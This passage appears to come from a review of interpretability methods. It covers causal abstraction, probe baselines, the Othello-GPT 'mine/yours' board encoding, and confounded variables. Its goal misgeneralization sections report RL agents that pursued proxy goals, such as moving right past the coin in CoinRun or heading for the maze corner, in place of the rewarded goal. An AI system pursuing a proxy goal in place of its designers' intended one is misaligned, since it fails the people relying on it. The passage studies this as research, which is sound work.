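In the example, the two sides could agree on all the facts. The sum *A* + *B* reliably controls the door. If that is enough to make the sum a cause, there is no illusion, and an analyst who only wants to steer the agent can use it. But the sum plays no part in how the agent decides in ordinary play, because nothing reads *A*, and *B* never changes. An analyst who wants to know what the agent represents needs the stricter standard that a cause must play such a part, and by that standard the result is misleading.

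### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one alignment may pass every test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. They searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks.

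*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the paper that found a readable "sentiment" variable in a random language network, treats this as the most fundamental of four problems. The others are random variation between data sets or training runs, explanations that fit badly even at their best, and measurements that do not match the claim, such as decoding results presented as evidence of what a network computes. Researchers can handle random variation with standard statistics, and comparisons with randomised networks help with mismatched claims, but more data will not help if several explanations fit equally well.

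The paper gives two reasons for this. The main problem for probes is underspecification, where many different predictors fit the same data. For interventions, it is overdetermination, where a network contains several paths that could each produce the behaviour, such as the paths through *B* and *C* in the key-and-door example. In real networks, disabling one component sometimes changes nothing because others compensate, which researchers call the "hydra effect".

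The paper recommends limiting the explanations that researchers may consider to reduce underspecification, and using more varied and more targeted interventions to reduce overdetermination. In the example, one such intervention would be to fix *B* at 0 during the swap. The door would then stay shut when the analyst copied the sum, but would still open when the analyst copied *C*.

The paper also recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model fitted to answer a stated set of questions about the network. It says researchers should specify which questions matter, how often each will arise, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Under this approach, "the agent represents *has key*" is incomplete until the analyst specifies which interventions' effects the claim should predict.

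### How well the safeguards work

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested it on networks whose algorithm they knew. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was true if the objects matched in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm for this task checks whether the objects match in both the left and middle pairs, does the same for the middle and right pairs, and returns true if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the objects match in the middle pair and whether they match in at least one outer pair, and returns true if both checks succeed. The researchers trained networks to respond to swaps in the second layer the way one of these algorithms would, then tried to align the networks with both algorithms.

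| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping checks | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Middle pair on its own | about 100% | about 65% | close to 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map supported both algorithms almost equally. But the training had placed each variable in its own neurons, so a linear map was certain to suit these networks. The experiment does not show that a linear map would suit a network that encodes its variables differently.

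Some networks store variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, then add the resulting vectors together. A linear map cannot separate the symbols properly, so an analyst who used only linear maps could wrongly conclude that the network does not store them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Allowing only linear maps also would not prevent the illusion with neurons *A* and *B*, because it arose from a rotation, which is linear.

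A second safeguard is to test the map on new inputs, but how new they are matters. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the random network. On the trained network, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the earlier success with random language models depended on memorising names.

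Testing on new inputs did not reveal the problem in the equality task. Each object is a list of four random numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new, but the map still scored over 80% on random networks. The three-pair task also used new objects, and the non-linear map supported both algorithms. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised particular examples, but not one that has learned a general rule for solving the task.

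Comparing the score with that of an untrained copy of the network, as is done with probes, can detect such a map. By this standard, the non-linear results for Pythia with shared names provide no evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such errors a low bar. Even with this correction, two algorithms may both fit the trained network better than they fit an untrained one, and the comparison does not show which of them the trained network uses.

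Analysts can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity instead of choosing one map. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only during training. The linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance, which began to improve around step 3,000. Together, these scores are more informative than any one of them because they show that the variable became easier to reach as the model learned to use it.

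However, there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. If one variable scores 90% with a linear map and another scores 98% with a small non-linear one, the theory doesn't determine which is the better description. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but allowing any map makes it possible to find support for almost any choice of variables. Researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding because of the Pythia results, but say they cannot justify this formally.

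### What it means to implement an algorithm

Philosophers were debating a similar problem long before these experiments. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be matched with the computation's steps, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the match must also preserve causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem revives the problem in a stronger form, because the maps it constructs do preserve causal structure under interventions.

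They illustrate the difficulty with a tiny circuit for the equality task. Its first component records whether the left pair is equal. Its second component compares all four objects and gives the final answer, which the output copies. No component records whether the right pair is equal, but an analyst can work it out, because the right pair is equal exactly when the answer matches the first component. With a suitable map, the circuit counts as computing both relations and then comparing them. But to set "left pair equal" to true, the analyst also has to make the second component compare only the right pair, which it never does by itself.

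One response is to restrict what counts as implementing an algorithm, for example by ruling out such contrived matches between parts and variables. The theorem would then not show that a network implements every algorithm, because most of the maps it allows would not count. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this response but are inclined to say that any alignment that meets the definition is an implementation, since it provides a way to control the network in terms of the algorithm, and a causal explanation should offer control. They admit that this is less convincing when the necessary interventions are too complex for anyone to find, as with the first object in the equality task.

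Geiger, Harding and Icard look to the purpose of explanation for limits on the choice of variables. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do in situations they have not tested. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the relations, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. Unlike a contrived map, a map that follows how the system processes its inputs gives a reason to expect this success. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this may be a good reason to prefer linear maps for neural networks. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

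This reply makes the dispute partly testable but does not settle it, because it gives no general rule for which maps to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks. For the key-and-door agent, an analyst could fit one map for "has key" and another for the pointless variable, using rooms with red and blue walls, and then test both in green and yellow rooms. If only the map for "has key" still predicts the effects of swaps, the analyst has good reason to prefer that variable. If both maps do, the choice must rest on other grounds, such as simplicity.

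## Does it matter whether a variable is defined absolutely or relative to the player?

When an analyst can't find a variable with a linear map, they can allow a more flexible map, with the risks just described, or try a different variable. One group studied a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it encoded the board non-linearly. A second group found a linear encoding in the same network by changing the labels.

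In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move must pass.

### A network that never sees the board

In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games in which both players chose at random among the legal moves. The network was trained to predict the next square played from a list of the squares played so far, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error was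 still only 0.02% for a network whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Some were linear, and others had one hidden layer, which let them compute non-linear combinations. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong in each of the network's eight layers.

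| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, untrained network | Non-linear probe, trained network | Non-linear probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
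| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

The linear probes did only a little better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The non-linear probes did far better on the trained network, so their accuracy did not come only from the probes' own computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The untrained network was a sensible control, and the conclusion was reasonable for the variable they had chosen.

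### The same activations with new labels

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then noticed that some neurons were active on every other move, as he describes in his blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. One of them responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

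Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. They used the first group's trained network unchanged. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, independently trained a new network of the same size and tried both sets of labels. All the probes in this table are linear, and the figures are again percentages of squares that the probes got wrong.

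| Layer | Mine, yours or empty, original network | Mine, yours or empty, new network | Black, white or empty, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24.6 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.1 |

With the new labels, linear probes made fewer errors in every layer than the non-linear probes had made with the old ones. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a calculation on top of a linear encoding, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello studies, had expected the encoding to be truly non-linear.

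### Why a linear probe misses the colour

Write *m* = 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and *m* = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Write *t* = 1 if black is about to move and *t* = −1 if white is. If 1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is *m* × *t*:

| About to move | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player about to move | 1 | 1 | 1 | black |
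| Black | opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | player about to move | 1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 | black |

Suppose a linear probe takes *m* and *t* as inputs and outputs "black" whenever *am* + *bt* + *c* is above zero. It classifies both black cases correctly only if *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to *c* > 0. It classifies both white cases correctly only if −*a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* ≤ 0, which add up to *c* ≤ 0. No value of *c* satisfies both, so the probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. For example, the rule "black if *m* + *t* is above 1" fails only when white is about to move and the disc is black.

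A probe fit in the usual way may do even worse than three out of four. If the four cases are equally common, the best-fitting probabilities are 50% for each, no better than tossing a coin. This explains most of the old results. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get 23.5% of squares wrong. The linear probes for black and white got between 20% and 25% wrong on the trained networks, so they had apparently learned very little beyond which squares were occupied.

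A non-linear probe can multiply *m* by *t* in its hidden layer, and Nanda suspects that the original probes did so. Both variables are available in the activations. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another network of the same design, and linear probes predicted whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy. Nanda also fitted a linear probe for black and white using only odd or only even moves. This holds *t* fixed, so colour and ownership become the same variable, up to a sign. The probe was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on the others once he swapped its predictions of black and white.

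The linear probes for black and white look even weaker against a stronger baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the board from a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring every later change of colour. This baseline got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black and white got 74%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline got 81% and the linear probe 99%. Who placed each disc therefore cannot fully explain the probe's high score, so the activations must also reflect the captures.

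Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. The network does not encode black and white linearly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it does not encode the board linearly. They compare the case to a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst looking for distance would call the encoding non-linear, but Newton's law uses the square of the distance.

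"Mine" and "yours" suit Othello for a similar reason. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network with relative variables can use one rule for both players. The neuron that Nanda noticed seems to respond when C0 (he numbers the rows from 0) is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", a pattern that makes C0 a legal move. A network that used black and white instead would need two versions of this rule and a check of whose turn it is.

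### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their non-linear probe reported a different colour for one disc. They repeatedly moved the activations **x** a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error *L* on the desired board:

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*/∂**x**

Here α sets the size of the step. They did this for the most recent move, at layer 4 and every later layer. Changing only one layer would probably not have been enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which still reflects the old board.

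If the edited board had *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. For example, if a board has eight legal moves and seven of the top eight predictions are legal, the error is 2. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they multiplied the linear probe's direction for "mine" by a constant and added the result to each layer's activations.

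| Edit | Average error without edit | Average error with edit | Boards with every move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | at least 94% |
| Non-linear probe, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | at least 97% |
| Adding the linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 | at least 95% |

The last column follows from how the researchers counted errors. Each wrong prediction replaces a right one, so it adds 2 to the error. An average error of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of boards had any error.

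These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board, but they don't show which labels describe it better. Within one position, the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black is the same as switching it between "yours" and "mine", and both descriptions predict the same new moves. The linear edit is simpler, and it confirms that the directions for "mine" and "yours" have the expected effect.

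Changing whose turn it is can help distinguish the two descriptions. If the network stored a board of black and white discs and used the turn only at the end, changing the turn should not affect that board. Baldwin added the direction for "black to play" after layer 1 in a position where white was about to move. The network's board did not change immediately, but the middle layers rebuilt it to match the new turn. The rebuilt board was imperfect, and in one example the network gave high probability to nearly all the right moves but also to two illegal ones. Edits at later layers had to be larger. These results are easier to explain if the network uses the turn to determine who owns each disc.

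Nanda and colleagues also found that they could detect which discs the latest move had captured with a linear probe. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" from a captured disc reduced the average error on the corresponding board from 1.686 to 0.486. Editing ownership directly had a more complete effect, but this result suggests that changes to the board are useful variables alongside the board itself.

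### Where edits fail

In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. The researchers took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network one of them, and changed the activations in a single layer to match the board after the other. They then compared the network's predictions with those it made when given the other move. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although probes were about as accurate there as anywhere. A one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes could read the board from it fairly well, but editing its activations did not influence its choice of move.

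An edit can also change more than the analyst intends. When Baldwin changed the disc on A1 from white to black, the disc on B2 changed too, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to B4. The directions for neighbouring squares overlap, and he could not tell whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had learned that one is a clue to the other. The same problem affected the Sokoban probes. He considers it infeasible to change ten or more discs with separate edits like this.

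As an alternative, Baldwin ran a probe backwards to calculate a full set of activations for a desired board, then overwrote everything in one layer with them. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. After earlier edits, the network mostly returned to the real board, and later edits destroyed calculations it needed to choose a move. The probe itself was most accurate in layer 6, so the layer where a variable is easiest to read may not be the best place to change it.

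Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, still edit the board by adding directions, and they reason that several such edits should combine by addition. They use only legal target boards whose legal moves differ from the original's. Without the second condition, an edit that does nothing would pass whenever the legal moves stayed the same.

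Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that their board features were highly similar. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work that such models learn the board. But they did not compare relative labels with absolute ones, so their results do not show whether all seven models encode ownership in the same way.

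### Legal moves from many local rules

Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, where players try to win. That version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the non-linear probe got at least 9.4% of squares wrong in every layer. Its predictions also depended on many squares that didn't directly determine whether a move was legal. The clean results from random play may therefore not fully carry over to an agent with a strategy.

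An accurate board probe also doesn't show how the network gets from the board to its moves. To test whether the network works out the whole board before applying the rules, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right with the first where the network's predicted moves were all right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when the probes only had to get the squares that made the moves legal right. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough to predict them. But the network still used the board then, since edits after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112.

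Individual neurons also suggest that the network uses a collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers found. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not always hold, because the move may have captured discs in another direction. Other parts of the network presumably correct the neuron when it is wrong.

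To look for such rules systematically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four tests in a row, such as whether D1 is "yours" or whether the last move captured E2. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network's moves remained accurate when the researchers replaced the activations of well-described neurons with the trees' predictions.

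Singh and colleagues then set to zero the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the central 4 by 4 squares, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. So the neurons affect the moves that their rules describe. But even when the right pattern was present, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases. They take this to mean that other mechanisms also predict the moves, and cite Maar's *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* on mechanisms that track changes of ownership across the whole board and do not fit short rules.

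In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises late in the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate of 0.01%, which counts only cases where the most probable move is illegal. An analyst who found a nearly perfect board representation and assumed that the network applied the exact rules to it would not have predicted this rise.

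### Trying both versions of a variable

An analyst should try both an absolute version of a variable and one relative to the agent before concluding that a network lacks the variable or encodes it non-linearly. Symmetries in the task can suggest which relative version to try. In Othello, swapping the disc colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, which suggests labelling each disc "mine" or "yours".

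The analyst can also fit separate probes for different contexts, as Nanda did with odd and even moves. If each probe works in its own context but gives reversed answers in the other, the chosen variable is probably a product of the context and something simpler. The analyst has to define the context correctly. In Othello, odd and even moves don't always show whose turn it is because players sometimes pass, so Baldwin used the player who was about to move.

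The same method would have helped with the key-and-door agent that tracks the number of steps to its next target, not to the door. The two numbers add up to eight before the pick-up and are equal afterwards. Write *d* for the steps to the next target, *D* for the steps to the door, and *s* for the stage of the task, with *s* = −1 before the pick-up and *s* = 1 afterwards. Then

*D* − 4 = *s* × (*d* − 4)

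This case is like the colour of a disc. A linear probe for *D* would work well within each stage, but its direction would reverse between the two, whereas the same linear probe for *d* would work in both.

Trying more variables also increases the chance of a false match, so each version needs the same controls, such as an untrained network and a strong baseline computed from the input. "Mine" and "yours" passed a demanding test by beating a baseline that was given who had placed every disc. A relative variable won't always be the better choice, and a network can use both kinds. Othello-GPT seems to use both, since whether it is black's or white's turn is an absolute variable.

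## What happens when the chosen variable usually coincides with another one?

In Othello, "mine" and "black" mean different things whenever white is about to move, so an analyst can use the data to test which label fits the network better. Other pairs of variables are confounded, meaning that they take matching values on most or all of the data. An analyst who has thought of only one variable in such a pair may find strong evidence for it even though the network uses the other.

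In the key-and-door room, "has key" and "the corner is empty" are always both true or both false, because the key leaves its corner at the moment the agent picks it up. A probe that reads only whether the corner is empty will get a perfect score on "has key", and testing it on new episodes won't reveal the mistake. Interchange interventions won't reveal it either, because the corner is empty in every source where the agent holds the key, so both variables lead to the same predictions. To separate them, a researcher could remove the key from the room before the agent reaches it. If the agent then tries to open the door, it was relying on the empty corner.

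Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if the topic and sentiment of a set of texts always change together, no analysis of those texts can separate the two.

Partial confounding is also a problem. If two variables agree on 95% of the data, a probe that reads the wrong one will be 95% accurate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified concepts consistently until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and did worse above that. For two variables that are each true half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of examples.

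### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained agents on confounded variables. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In one environment, the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, during training, but was in a random reachable place in the test levels.

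The agent generally ignored the coin in the test levels and carried on to the end. An analyst who saw only the training levels would have concluded that the agent seeks the coin. A probe for the distance to the coin would have seemed to confirm this, even if the network tracked the wall beside the coin instead.

Even in the test levels, the agent's success rate is easy to misread, because the coin is often on the agent's way to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead used the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident as their baseline. Their agent missed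 the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have had some influence.

Ruling out the coin still leaves at least two variables, "further right" and "closer to the end wall". To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it was simply moving right.

The critic is the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before it did. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have chosen the wall, but that goal does not explain why the agent kept going after passing through it.

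### A maze with cheese near one corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 agents to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese could be anywhere in a square region at the top right corner, and the region's size ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares across the agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the agent with the 5 by 5 region. The cheese was always so close to the corner in this agent's training mazes that "goes to the cheese" and "goes to the top right" described nearly the same behaviour.

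The researchers tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside this region. Each maze had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. An analyst who had seen only training mazes might have predicted 100% if they thought the agent was seeking the cheese, or close to zero if they thought it was seeking the corner.

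The agent's choices were not random. Using three distances, a simple statistical model predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. Cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away, so this suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close. A single variable called "the goal" would hide this pattern.

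Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels visibly tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. This comparison separates the effect of the cheese's location from that of the rest of the maze. The channels also seem to carry a little other information, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese's location was the same.

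The network seems to have separate mechanisms for the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues subtracted its activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. They constructed a similar difference for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Both edits worked when applied together. The reverse edits, adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference, did not have the opposite effects. The 11 channels are only part of the mechanism, because moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing them.

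### How often the variables must disagree in training

A few exceptions in training can change which variable an agent uses. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety and kept using location as a clue until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

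*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the true one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training guarantees only a result within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce such an agent. With 1% of levels distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese could be within 0.01 of a perfect score. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the CoinRun result shows that ordinary training sometimes does much better.

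They also prove that the problem disappears if training minimises the largest expected shortfall that any choice of levels could produce. If an agent ignored the cheese, an adversary choosing the levels would move the cheese away from the corner. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but some agents still pursued the wrong goal.

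### Colour, shape or a single colour channel

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a clue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned the goal's colour, not its shape. An analyst could have concluded from the training levels only that it seeks yellow lines.

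*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the test. The agent received images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because the gem was the only object it could see.

They therefore built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes and objects that were always visible at the reduced size. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Most agents still strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to it, as if they had learned the line's shape.

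The explanation seems to be how the agent receives colours. An image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The objects appear as follows on a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
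| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that finds yellow lines through the green channel can't detect a red line, so it will go to the yellow gem instead, while an agent that uses the red channel can't detect a green line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often each agent took the yellow gem over the red line.

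The colour channel doesn't fully explain which object an agent chooses. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both the green line and the yellow gem, so something else, possibly shape, must determine its choice. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

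An analyst choosing between "colour" and "shape" would have missed a variable that mattered more than either. The results also limit what anyone can conclude from a single network, because two agents with the same design, task and training procedure used different variables but would have looked the same in the training levels.

### Finding a missing variable by sorting the inputs

In these experiments, the researchers already suspected which variables were confounded. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find a variable that is missing from the analyst's model. They demonstrate it on GPT-2-small, a language model with 12 layers, which they trained on a logic task. Each input contains six symbols, and the correct output is

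*o*₅ = (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃

Here *o*₁ is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, *o*₂ is true if the first and sixth differ, and *o*₃ is true if the second and fourth are the same. Each is true half the time. The trained model answered 99.7% of test inputs correctly.

If the three variables are independent, *o*₃ alone matches the output on 87.5% of inputs. The two differ in only one of the eight combinations, when *o*₁ and *o*₂ are true and *o*₃ is false. Activations that contain only *o*₃ can therefore easily be mistaken for an encoding of the output.

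The same problem affects interchange interventions. Suppose an analyst believes that some activations encode the output, but they encode only *o*₃. The analyst would then expect copying them from a source into a base to give the source's output. Instead, the network will combine *o*₃ from the source with "*o*₁ and *o*₂" from the base. The result will still match the source's output if "*o*₁ and *o*₂" has the same value in both inputs, but otherwise it may not.

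| "*o*₁ and *o*₂" in the base | "*o*₁ and *o*₂" in the source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | all |
| true | true | 1/16 | all |
| false | true | 3/16 | half |
| true | false | 3/16 | half |

If the activations cleanly encode *o*₃, the expected interchange intervention accuracy for the output is 13/16, or about 81%. Swapping irrelevant activations would score about 53%. Li and colleagues found a candidate alignment for the output that scored about 78%. This is close to the score a clean encoding of *o*₃ would produce, even though it looks like a noisy encoding of the output.

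Their method for telling the difference has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the interpretation.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Try swaps between all pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swap has the predicted result in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
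4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what the members of each group have in common.

Finding the largest such group is generally too slow, so an algorithm starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time.

In the logic task, the inputs split into two groups. Swaps mostly worked within each group and mostly failed between them. "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was false in the larger group and true in the smaller one, as the calculation above would predict. Classifiers could sort new inputs into the correct group, given either the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ or features computed from the model's activations.

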